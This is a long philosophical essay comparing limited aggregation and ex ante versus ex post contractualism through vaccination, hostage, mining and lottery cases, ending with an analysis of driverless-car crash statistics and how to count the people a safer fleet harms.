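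Horton's main argument against accepting reversals uses two pairs of buttons, with buttons for A and B on your left and for C and D on your right. You may press one from each pair. If your arms are too short to reach both sides at once, you seem to face two separate choices and should press B and then D. If your arms were slightly longer, you could make a single choice and press A and C together. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant, because you can combine either left button with either right one and so face two separate decisions in both cases. In the merged wards, by contrast, treating B makes it impossible to treat C, so the hospital has to judge everything together.

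Hart also points out that combinations often behave this way. A football team can beat one with better individual players who don't play well together. This answers the charge that reversals are incoherent, but they would still be awkward for a health service that has to accept or reject a package of treatments as a whole. Under limited aggregation, a package could win even though each part of it would have lost on its own, so whoever groups the treatments could also decide who gets help.

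The same tension appears when decisions come one after another. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) finds that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles of consistent choice over time, even without risk. Wu argues that those principles are mistaken because they also conflict with ordinary judgements, such as those about when people may favour themselves.

The versions differ in the mixed-group cases. With the strengths used here, the results are:

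| Version | Lifeboat | Three fingers against a billion | Paraplegia added to one side, limbs to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the strongest claim anywhere | Turns around | No switch | No switch |
| Relevant to the strongest claim on the other side | Keeps going | Switches | No switch |
| Strongest claims matched first | Keeps going | No switch | Switches |
| Rüger's constraint | Keeps going | No switch | Switches |
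| Hart's closest match | Keeps going | No switch | No switch |

All five still allow circular choices, and all five reverse some verdicts when wards merge.

Some philosophers avoid even these problems by drawing one fixed line between serious and minor harms. On a simple version of this view, we add up the serious harms and consider the minor ones only to break ties. If the line falls between losing a limb and losing a finger, saving ten limbs takes priority over saving any number of fingers, whoever else is in the water, so the lifeboat would have gone to save the limbs from the start. This priority is fixed, so there are no circles or reversals. The drawback, as with Dorsey's threshold for life projects, is that any number of harms just below the line count for less than a single harm just above it. A relative test of relevance is largely meant to avoid this result.

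### What each view has to know

The person-by-person views all measure a claim by comparing how the same person fares under two options. Jones's claim to immediate rescue is a claim to avoid the extra shocks. His crushed hand is not part of it, because the hand will be crushed whether the rescuers act now or in an hour. Lazar defines the size of a person's interest as the difference between how she fares under each option, and he focuses on choices between two options because a third would complicate the measurement.

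| Way of judging | What it needs as input |
|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | The total wellbeing under each option |
| Taurek's coin toss | Who would survive under each option |
| Strongest individual objection | The largest loss to any one person under each option, compared with the alternative |
| Limited aggregation | Each person's loss compared with the alternative, how badly off she would be, and which losses are close enough to count |

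Totals can't supply this information, and neither can a full list of how many people end up at each level of wellbeing. Suppose three people would have scores of 10, 50 and 90 under the first option, and that under the second option one of them would have 20, one 60 and one 70. Here are two ways this could happen:

| Person | First option | Second option, case 1 | Second option, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
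| Ann | 10 | 20 (+10) | 70 (+60) |
| Bob | 50 | 60 (+10) | 20 (−30) |
| Cara | 90 | 70 (−20) | 60 (−30) |
| *Total* | *150* | *150* | *150* |

If the strength of a claim depends only on the size of the change, Cara has the strongest claim in case 1, which supports the first option, and Ann has the strongest claim in case 2, which supports the second. A rule that adds up scores ranks the two options equally in both cases.

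Scanlon can stipulate what Jones and each viewer would lose, but a health service comparing two treatments would have to estimate what each patient would lose. A randomised trial would show the scores under each treatment, but these are the same in both cases, so the service couldn't tell from the trial whose claim is strongest.

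## A mass vaccination with known or unknown victims

Jones's rescuers know who will suffer if they wait, and how badly, but a health service that approves a vaccine may know only that it will fail a few children out of many. If we compare claims person by person, we have to decide how strong a complaint each child has when any of them might be one of the few. Contractualists give two main answers. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, distinguishes them with a set of vaccination cases and defends the ex ante answer.

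### Three vaccines for a million children

A virus will kill a million young children unless the health service vaccinates them. It can produce only one of these vaccines, and every child will get the same one:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed. Otherwise it does nothing and the child dies. Whether it works for one child is independent of whether it works for another.
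- **Vaccine 3** is certain to leave 999,000 children unharmed. It does nothing for the other 1,000 because of a feature of their genes, and the service knows who they are.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The children's expected wellbeing is then:

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999,000 | 8 | 9.99 | 10 |
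| Each of the 1,000 with the genetic feature | 8 | 9.99 | 0 |
| *Expected deaths* | *0* | *1,000* | *1,000* |

*Ex ante contractualism* compares these prospects, so it discounts each child's complaint about dying by how unlikely she is to die. Every child expects to gain 1.99 from vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, so nobody has a complaint against vaccine 2. With vaccine 3, the 1,000 children it fails would each lose 8 compared with vaccine 1, while the others would each gain only 2. The strongest complaint is therefore against vaccine 3, and the service should choose vaccine 1 over it. The full ranking is vaccine 2, then 1, then 3.

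Under *ex post contractualism*, the key fact is that vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail somebody. Whoever dies would have lived with vaccine 1, so she has an undiscounted complaint of 8, compared with 2 for a child who loses the use of a leg. The service should therefore prefer vaccine 1 to both of the others, and would probably be indifferent between vaccines 2 and 3.

The two views can differ greatly. On these figures, the ex ante view favours vaccine 2 until the risk of death reaches 20 per cent, when 200,000 children would die, whereas the ex post view favours vaccine 1 even if the risk is one in 100,000 and about ten children would die.

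Both verdicts against vaccine 3 depend on not adding up complaints. Under limited aggregation, a complaint of 2 might be just strong enough to count against a complaint of 8, as it is with the one-quarter threshold used for Voorhoeve's procedure. The complaints about paralysed legs would then total 999,000 × 2 = 1,998,000, compared with 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 for the deaths, so the service should use vaccine 3 even though 1,000 known children would die.

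### One child at a time

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child, whom Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls Clara. If Clara were the only child at risk, anyone who cared about her would choose vaccine 2, since 9.99 is more than 8. The mass vaccination repeats this choice for a million children. If the service uses vaccine 2, it can tell every family afterwards that it did what was best for their child, given what anybody knew, which it couldn't tell any family if it used vaccine 1.

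This argument relies on the *ex ante Pareto principle*. If one option gives every person higher expected wellbeing than any other option does, we should choose it.

Defenders of the ex post view reply that Clara, vaccinated alone, would very probably survive, while among a million children at least one is practically certain to die. But if Clara took vaccine 2 alone and died, she would have had no complaint about the choice. Frick finds it odd that a child who dies in the mass vaccination should have one merely because another child would probably have died if she had lived. As Suikkanen explains the objection, the reply strengthens this child's complaint by appealing to other children's misfortunes in other possible outcomes, which is close to the summing that contractualists reject.

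### Losing the test results

Rüger thinks contractualists should resist the single-child argument, though he finds it seductive. In his slightly changed version of vaccine 3, the service has tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine will do nothing, but the computer system fails and the list is lost before anyone sees the names.

Since any child might be on the list, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and an expected wellbeing of 9.99. The ex ante view now permits vaccine 3, although it will fail the same children as before. Frick accepts this result in a similar case, where a test could identify the children but would cost too much. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether anyone can read the list.

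The ex ante view also gives every child an interest in the list of names staying lost. If vaccines 1 and 3 are the only options and the service knows the names, it must use vaccine 1, which gives each child 8. If it doesn't know them, it may use vaccine 3, which gives each child an expected 9.99. Before the test, every family therefore has better prospects if nobody runs it.

An older example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau raises the same worry. A hundred labourers are about to till a field with one unexploded mine in it. Only you can clear the mine, but you would catch pneumonia doing so. If you don't clear it, it will injure one labourer, and the injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Counting pneumonia as 1, each labourer's complaint on the ex ante view is 10 × 1 per cent = 0.1, against your 1, so you may leave the mine where it is.

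### The hostage in the last box

In Rüger's most forceful example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, which stops bullets but shatters. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta or at the other 25. Zeta would die, while the debris would permanently disfigure the others and reduce each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

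Contractualists will spare Zeta, because each of the others loses far less than she would. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the one made of ordinary glass. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is:

- **if the villain shoots at the ordinary box:** 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- **if he shoots at the other 25:** 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Shooting at the ordinary box is better for every hostage ex ante, so the ex ante view requires you to let that person die.

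This verdict depends on the number of hostages. With 19 people in the heavy boxes, you should spare the person in the ordinary one, but with 21, you should not. A utilitarian who added up the losses would switch verdicts at the same point, because 20 losses of 0.5 equal one loss of 10. Whenever everyone has the same prospects, the option that is best for each person ex ante also has the highest expected total. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating".

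Rüger replies that adding hostages does not make any one of them more badly disfigured, and contractualists usually give this reason for refusing to add up small harms. A defender of the ex ante view could say that the number does affect each hostage, because with more boxes she is less likely to be in the dangerous one. That would matter to a hostage choosing for herself. But somebody is already standing in the ordinary box, and the other boxes don't make that person any safer.

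### Checking every stage

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. The view would seem to allow forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments if this advanced medicine enough to improve everyone's prospects.

Frick responds with what Suikkanen calls a "decomposition test". If a policy involves several stages, the people carrying it out must be able to justify each voluntary act to every person at the time they do it. The draw might pass, but the experiments wouldn't, because by then the researchers would be hurting a particular unwilling person for the sake of others. The test also rules out choosing an organ donor by lottery and then killing him. Vaccine 2 passes, because nobody does anything further to the children after injecting them.

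Rüger's example challenges this test, though he directs it against the ex ante view as a whole. The service can choose between two vaccines, each of which will fail exactly 1,000 unknown children, but a different 1,000. It picks one at random and then, before the first injection, learns the names of the children this vaccine will fail. Rüger thinks it should carry on, because switching would amount to an unnecessary second lottery that favours one group of 1,000 over the other.

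The decomposition test seems to require the switch. When the injections begin, 1,000 identified children are certain to die if the service uses the vaccine it picked, while the other vaccine gives nobody more than about a 1 in 1,000 risk. The same would be true whatever names were on the list, so the service knows in advance that it will have to abandon whichever vaccine's victims it identifies first.

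In other cases the test isn't strict enough, because it protects a victim only if somebody identifies her in time. In the villain example with opaque boxes, nobody learns who is in the ordinary box before the villain fires, so letting him fire at it is justifiable at every stage.

### Deciding as if you knew

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve used conflicts like these to argue against the ex ante Pareto principle in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They argue that if you lack some information but can work out that you would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be, you should make that choice now.

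There are 26 possibilities for who is in the ordinary box. A contractualist who knew who it was would spare that person, whoever it was, so she should do so without knowing. The same argument applies to vaccine 3 when the list is lost, because she would choose vaccine 1 if she knew the thousand names, whichever they were.

It doesn't quite apply to vaccine 2. Since the children's results are independent, there is a chance that nobody will die, and anyone who knew that nobody would die would choose vaccine 2. But the chance is less than 1 in 10^434, and it would be strange if the verdict depended on it.

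The argument won't persuade everyone, because it depends on the premise that we should spare Zeta when we know who she is. A utilitarian would let her die either way, since 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 is more than 10, and so could accept both the ex ante Pareto principle and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's advice. Only people who refuse to add up small harms when the victims are known have to give up either the principle or the advice.

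Defenders of the ex ante view would give up the advice. They could say that people should justify decisions with the information they had, and that nobody can be blamed for failing to act on a list that doesn't exist. But excusing someone for not knowing who will die is different from treating her ignorance as a reason to cause a death. In the villain case, you know that shooting at the ordinary box will kill somebody who could have escaped unharmed.

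### One miner or thousands

Psychological studies have so far had mixed results on whether people care more about identified victims. Frick argues that people sometimes should. In his example, as Suikkanen describes it, a miner called Gareth will almost certainly die unless the mine spends all its available money on rescuing him. The same money could pay for safety work that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average.

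Gareth would die without rescue, while rescuing him would deny each of the other miners a 2 percentage point reduction in their risk of death. His complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs, so on the ex ante view, the mine should rescue him. This seems reasonable with 100 miners. But with a million, rescuing Gareth would lead to about 20,000 more deaths, and the ex ante view still requires it because the other miners' individual complaints haven't changed.

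Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives an even more extreme example. A lottery will kill a trillion people out of a quintillion, and you can either stop it or prevent a man named Ted from losing his left hand. Each person in the lottery has only a one in a million risk of death. If that risk gives each of them too weak a claim to compete with Ted's certain loss of a hand, the ex ante view implies that you should save Ted's hand.

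Frick accepts that his view goes too far when there are 1,000 other miners. He suggests that contractualism covers only part of morality and that we should also consider overall wellbeing. Rüger calls this ad hoc. Defenders of the ex post view could make the same appeal to wellbeing to avoid leaving a million children on crutches. The appeal also doesn't help in the villain case, because it gives another reason to let the villain shoot at the ordinary box.

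Francis also objects that if we add up effects on wellbeing without any limit, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. We therefore need a theory that lets many statistical deaths outweigh one identified death but doesn't let headaches do so. If we had one, it would handle these cases without the contractualist part.

The ex post view handles large numbers of miners better, but Frick thinks it is wrong about the case with 100, because it implies that two expected deaths outweigh Gareth's. Rüger replies that two expected deaths are not the same as two certain ones. The safety work has only about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two miners, and a 13 per cent chance of saving nobody. A sensible ex post view should take these odds into account, and might still favour rescuing Gareth.

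### Air travel and other ordinary risks

A more serious problem for the ex post view is that it could forbid many useful activities. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and anyone who dies this way has a much stronger complaint than a passenger who would otherwise have to take a train. Suikkanen notes that several philosophers have made this objection about aviation and bridge building. It also applies to ordinary vaccines. Francis imagines vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, with a vaccine that has a one in a million chance of killing each child. About 100 children will die, although vaccination is in every child's interests beforehand.

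One reply is that banning these activities would also kill people. Without planes, some patients would die waiting for a transplant organ or a specialist. This may justify aviation as a whole, but it would be hard to justify holiday flights this way.

Another reply limits the ex post view to cases where somebody is certain to suffer the harm. Reibetanz Moreau takes this position, but Steuwer points out that it makes the verdict depend on trivial details. If a coin toss will harm one of two people, the harm is certain, but not if there is a remote possibility that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody. The restriction would also remove the ex post objection to vaccine 2, because there is a 1 in 10^434 chance that every child survives.

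Francis thinks the ex post view has a more fundamental problem, which is that it fails to respect the *separateness of persons*, the idea that different people's losses don't combine into one big loss suffered by a single person. He compares three lotteries with 100 million tickets. If somebody holds the winning ticket, that person dies.

| Lottery | Who has tickets | Risk to each player | Chance that somebody dies |
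|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 99 million people, with one each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Unfair | Ted, with 99 million | 99% | 99% |
| Single player | Bill, with one | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

In each case you can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Suppose that broken fingers don't count against near-certain death. Then you should stop the unfair lottery to save Ted, and on the ex post view, you should stop the fair one too. But when only Bill is at risk, you should clearly prevent the broken fingers. People often drive to hospital with injuries like this, even though driving puts pedestrians at a small risk of death.

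Bill's risk is the same in the fair lottery as when he plays alone. If his claim doesn't make the broken fingers irrelevant when he is the only player, it shouldn't do so when other people also have tickets. The same is true of every other player, so nobody in the fair lottery has a claim strong enough to make the fingers irrelevant.

Michael Otsuka, who defends the ex post view, would answer that the strong claim belongs to whoever is going to die, a real person we can't yet name. Francis applies this to Bill, supposing that his ticket is going to win. If that gives Bill a strong claim, he also has it when he plays alone, and we can't decide whether to help him without knowing the result of the draw. If he has a strong claim only when other people play, its strength depends on their risks as well as his.

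Adding up risks of death may still differ from adding up headaches. Rüger points out that as more miners work in a dangerous mine, it becomes more likely that someone will die. However many headaches we add up, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache. This is a reason to care about the total risk in the fair lottery, but it doesn't show that any individual player has a stronger claim.

### Adding the risk to the harm

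Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He judges complaints ex post and never discounts a death because it was unlikely. But he lets people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. If somebody plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still object to the risk.

With vaccine 1, each child can complain about losing the use of a leg and about having been certain to lose it. With vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about her death and about the 1 in 1,000 risk. Suikkanen says if complaints about risk are strong enough, the complaint against vaccine 1 is stronger, so the service should choose vaccine 2.

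They would have to be very strong. Suppose that a complaint about risk is k times the expected loss, measured from full health. The total complaints are then:

- **against vaccine 1:** 2 + 2k
- **against vaccine 2, from a child who dies:** 10 + 0.01k

Vaccine 2 is better only if k is above about 4, which means that having been certain to lose the use of a leg would have to be more than about four times as bad as losing it. With k at about 4, the complaint of the person who survived Russian roulette would be about two-thirds as strong as a complaint about being killed, although Suikkanen suggests that it could be much weaker.

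He points out that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts a contractualist starts with, since we can choose how much weight to give to risk. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means the view doesn't help someone who is unsure which vaccine to use.

His treatment of the miners is more informative. If Gareth is left to die, he can also complain that he couldn't rely on other people for help when he needed it. This could justify rescuing him even if that led to about two accidental deaths. But if a million miners are at risk, a policy of always rescuing the trapped miner would make everyone's life much more dangerous, and complaints about that danger could outweigh his.

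### Does it matter why we don't know?

Steuwer proposes *objective ex ante contractualism*, which discounts complaints only when the outcome is a matter of real chance. If the outcome is already fixed but unknown, the complaint counts in full.

He illustrates this with "Dust", a variation on the Wheel case. The government would release a cloud of dust over California instead of spinning a wheel, and exactly one Californian has a genetic condition that makes the dust fatal. Nobody knows who this person is, but "the Californian with the genetic condition" already refers to a particular person, whom the dust is certain to kill. Here, unlike in Wheel, the government should therefore let Bob Johnson lose his leg.

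This solves the problem of the lost list. The 1,000 children have the same genes whether or not anyone can read their names, so choosing vaccine 3 is equally wrong in both cases. The person in the ordinary glass box also has a full complaint.

The verdict on vaccine 2 is less clear. According to Rüger, Frick intends all the probabilities in his cases to reflect limited knowledge, not real chance. If something in each child's body already determines whether vaccine 2 will work, Steuwer's view would seem to favour vaccine 1. A real vaccine's side effects probably depend on genes, earlier infections and luck. Gelman and Mikhaeil's contrast between the revolvers and the snakebite antidotes raised a similar problem. Here too, a parent who cannot learn the outcome in advance has the same reason to want vaccine 2 for her child, whether or not that outcome is already determined.

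Objective chance doesn't help statistical victims either. Francis imagines a truly random lottery that will kill 800 of the eight million people in New York. You can save either those 800 or one identified man. Steuwer thinks saving the man is defensible, and argues that describing the alternative as 800 deaths instead of eight million small risks already assumes the ex post view. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, because if you save the man, eight million people will have faced a small risk and 800 of them will be dead.

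### Keeping small risks of death in the count

Francis's own view changes how limited aggregation works under risk. In Voorhoeve's procedure, a claim's strength determines how much it adds to the total, whether it can make weaker claims irrelevant, and whether it can avoid being made irrelevant itself. Francis separates these roles:

- **How much a claim adds to the total** depends on the person's expected loss.
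- **Whether it can make other claims irrelevant** also depends on her expected loss.
- **Whether it stays relevant** depends on the worst that could happen to her.

Suppose you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one in ten thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. Each New Yorker's expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a death, but her claim stays relevant because her life is at stake. The New Yorkers' claims add up to 800 expected deaths, so you should help them, even though there is a 99.99 per cent chance that they would all have survived anyway. The most common ex ante and ex post views would both favour the Texans.

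In the fair lottery, the players' tiny risks can't make the broken fingers irrelevant, so you should prevent the broken fingers if there are enough of them. Francis also allows policies that are in everyone's ex ante interests, such as using vaccine 2.

The philosopher Joe Horton objects to views with this kind of result. If one random Californian is going to die and everyone in Texas is going to have a migraine, Francis's view favours preventing the migraines, provided there are enough of them. But it would favour saving the Californian if we knew who was going to die, and Horton finds this combination bizarre.

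Francis replies that a person who is certain to die unless we help has a powerful complaint that nobody has when the victim is unknown. He also thinks we already accept such deaths. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. In-flight entertainment systems make up 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If they cause a proportional share of pollution, making them kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making them.

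This comparison may show only that people rarely think about where pollution comes from. If airlines published an annual estimate of deaths caused by pollution from making seat-back screens, more passengers might choose to do without them.

### A gun and a closed box

A recent argument gives contractualists another reason to favour some victims over others. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* in December 2025, imagines that you must do one of two things:

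- **Gun:** fire a six-chamber revolver containing one bullet at a person in front of you.
- **Box:** destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person.

Zameska argues that you should destroy the box rather than toss a coin, even though the expected number of deaths is 1/6 either way. Contractualism is about justifying actions to real people. To work out what they could object to, contractualists imagine the *standpoints* of those an action affects. The standpoint of the person facing the gun is *definite* because somebody certainly occupies it, while that of a person in the box is *indefinite* because the box may be empty.

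If the box is empty, firing the gun would put a real person at risk to protect nobody. If the box is occupied, Zameska thinks either choice is justifiable, because each person could object that they would die. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable in every case, while firing the gun is justifiable only if somebody is inside.

The claim about the occupied box looks doubtful. If somebody is inside, destroying the box will certainly kill them, while the gun probably wouldn't fire a bullet. Zameska treats the two complaints as equal because the version of ex post contractualism under discussion doesn't discount harms by their probability. Someone who does discount them, or who decides as she would with full information about the box, would fire the gun if she knew the box was occupied, so destroying the box is no longer guaranteed to be justifiable.

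The argument doesn't obviously separate vaccine 2 from vaccine 3 either, since all the children exist and in both cases some of them are practically certain to die. The argument would matter more in the mine case, where Gareth is certainly trapped but there may never be a second miner whom the safety work would have saved. Zameska suggests that it could give contractualists a reason to favour identified victims and to discount some complaints ex post.

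### What compensation can repair

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism struggles to explain why we should compensate the victims of useful but risky activities. If the service justified vaccine 2 to every child by pointing to her prospects, for example, that justification still holds if she dies. On this view, the service has nothing to compensate her parents for.

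Compensation has a clearer role when a policy isn't in everyone's interests. People who live under a flight path but never fly bear a small risk for the benefit of others. A promise to pay for injuries and damage could improve their prospects enough to make the risk acceptable to them. On the ex post view, compensation matters because it reduces the harm the victim is left with.

But compensation can reduce a victim's complaint only if the victim survives. Suppose that good support for disabled children raised the value of life with a paralysed leg from 8 to 9. Each child's complaint against vaccine 1 would fall from 2 to 1. A child who died after receiving vaccine 2 could not be compensated, and her complaint would rise from 8 to 9 because the life she could have had with vaccine 1 would be better. Compensation therefore strengthens the ex post case for vaccine 1, but vaccine 2 is still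 better on the ex ante view, by 9.99 to 9.

Compensation also requires finding the victims. The service will know which children died of the virus after receiving vaccine 2, but nobody will ever know which of the 3.3 million people who died from air pollution would have lived if airlines had done without screens. A fund could pay a little to everyone who breathed the polluted air, but the families of those who died because of the screens would get no more than anyone else.

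## Driverless cars that save lives overall

When engineers set how fast a fleet of driverless cars travels or how much room the cars leave a cyclist, the choice takes effect in every car at once and affects everyone who uses the same roads. One large fleet now appears to injure far fewer people than human drivers would, but its crash records can't show how many of the people it does injure would have been safe if humans had been driving.

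### What the crash records show

The largest record belongs to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply roughly these counts:

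| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates. The company leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, but the mid-2026 results are the company's own.

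These reductions are too large to be due to chance, though the last one depends on about three crashes. Even if the benchmark of 58 is exactly right, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction from 85 to 99 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below the human one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where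 there were two crashes, the rate was slightly higher than for humans.

For injury crashes, the preprint found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82, but the human benchmarks are very different. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They include Oakland and other surrounding areas, and they don't adjust for unreported crashes. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so the two percentages are still similar. The percentage reduction is therefore better established than the number of injury crashes avoided.

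The assessment isn't fully independent either, because companies write the crash reports and Waymo supplied the mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies don't have to disclose their mileage and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer it, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates per mile.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers were involved in only about one every 45 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, such a fleet would average about six fatal crashes, but it would still have three or fewer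 about 15 per cent of the time.

Waymo also cites its own reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the fleet saves lives, but the road data have not yet shown that it does.

### The people a safer fleet injures

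The difference between 1,024 injury crashes and 183, which is 841, is a net figure, like the extra survivors in a drug trial. The fleet may have prevented 841 crashes and added none, or prevented all 1,024 and added 183 that would not have happened with human drivers. More miles of driving would not narrow this range. The number of people injured is also unknown, because the federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash.

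The true number is probably close to 183, because most crashes depend on two road users reaching the same place within a second or so of each other. A different driver would have set off a little later or braked a little sooner, so different people would have met at the junction. With about a thousand injury crashes spread across cities of millions, very few people would be hurt in both versions of events.

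Counting the people a fleet harms is therefore a poor way to judge it. If the city replaced its human drivers with equally careful human drivers, nearly all the victims would change too, yet it would be strange to call that policy harmful. Harm aversion has a related problem, which also arose with the six- and seven-chamber revolvers. If the two sets of victims hardly overlap, a fleet passes the harm-averse rule only when it reduces injuries by a fraction greater than λ/(1 + λ). A decision maker who counts harms double (λ = 1) would reject a fleet that prevented 40 per cent of injuries. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would pass for any λ below about 4.6.

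Some victims have a more specific complaint, that the car did something a competent driver would not have done. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and probably made the injuries worse. Investigators can find such cases by examining crashes one at a time, but not by looking at a crash rate, which also includes collisions that no driver could have avoided.

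The types of crash suggest that the fleet changes who gets hurt. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, from 404 to 15, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88. The front-to-rear share of the total therefore rose from about a sixth to nearly half. The robotaxi is probably the car in front in most of these crashes. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times, and the Waymo car hit another vehicle twice.

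Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), found a similar shift across all the companies that file federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort the reports by crash type and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of ADS crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes the comparison included. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. The second result is less certain because the federal data provide no direct way to check how well the model identified those crashes. These shares also don't show how often crashes happen or whether the victims would have been hurt anyway.

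The population-level criterion is easier to assess because it concerns only whether any recognisable group is worse off on average. So far, no group clearly is. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate for cyclists 1.19 times that of human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

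Part of the improvement comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures somebody. Having fewer people on the road who could be hurt is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that the cars drive better.

The comparison also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven the same miles. But some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. At Waymo's reported injury rate, though, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the human drivers they replace to have as many injury crashes.

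### Five hundred deaths that count as zero

A manufacturer can make the same fleet safer or more dangerous by changing how fast the cars drive. Beckers and colleagues imagine a company deciding whether its cars should drive at the speed limit or at 80 per cent of it. A rider's chance of dying on a trip is one in a million at the limit and one in two million at the lower speed. They assign a utility of 1 to a quick arrival, 0.9 to a slower one and −1,000,000 to death.

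| Per trip | Speed limit | 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | about 0 | about 0.4 |
| Expected harm, with a quick arrival as the default | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Expected harm, with the small risks weighted as zero | 0 | 0.1 |

At the speed limit, the risk of death subtracts one unit on average, which cancels the value of arriving quickly. At the lower speed, it subtracts half a unit, leaving a net value of 0.4. The slower car also does less expected harm. The expected harm at the speed limit is 0.5 rather than 1, because half of the riders who die would have died at the lower speed too, so the choice of speed didn't cause their deaths.

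In the example, most people still prefer the faster car after hearing these numbers. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a case where taking expectations leads to an unreasonable conclusion. As in their reply to Norcross, they give the small chance of a fatal accident a weight of zero. The delay is then the only harm left, so the faster car counts as less harmful.

Suppose the fleet makes a billion trips. At the speed limit about 1,000 riders die, and at the lower speed about 500. The manufacturer's choice leads to about 500 more deaths, and there is almost no chance that the number will be below 400. But if we count each rider's risk as zero and then add up the riders, the total is zero no matter how many trips the fleet makes.

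Overweighting small risks fails just as badly, as it also did with the poison gas. On the curve used for the draft, the same 500 deaths would count as about 3.4 million.

Whether the risk gets zero weight also depends on whether trips are considered separately or together. Somebody who makes 1,000 trips a year runs an additional risk of one in 2,000 each year, and about one in 40 over 50 years, which few people would ignore. Riders may weigh the risk of each trip separately, but a company that sets the speed for all of them should add up the risks before weighting them, and the total is too large to ignore.

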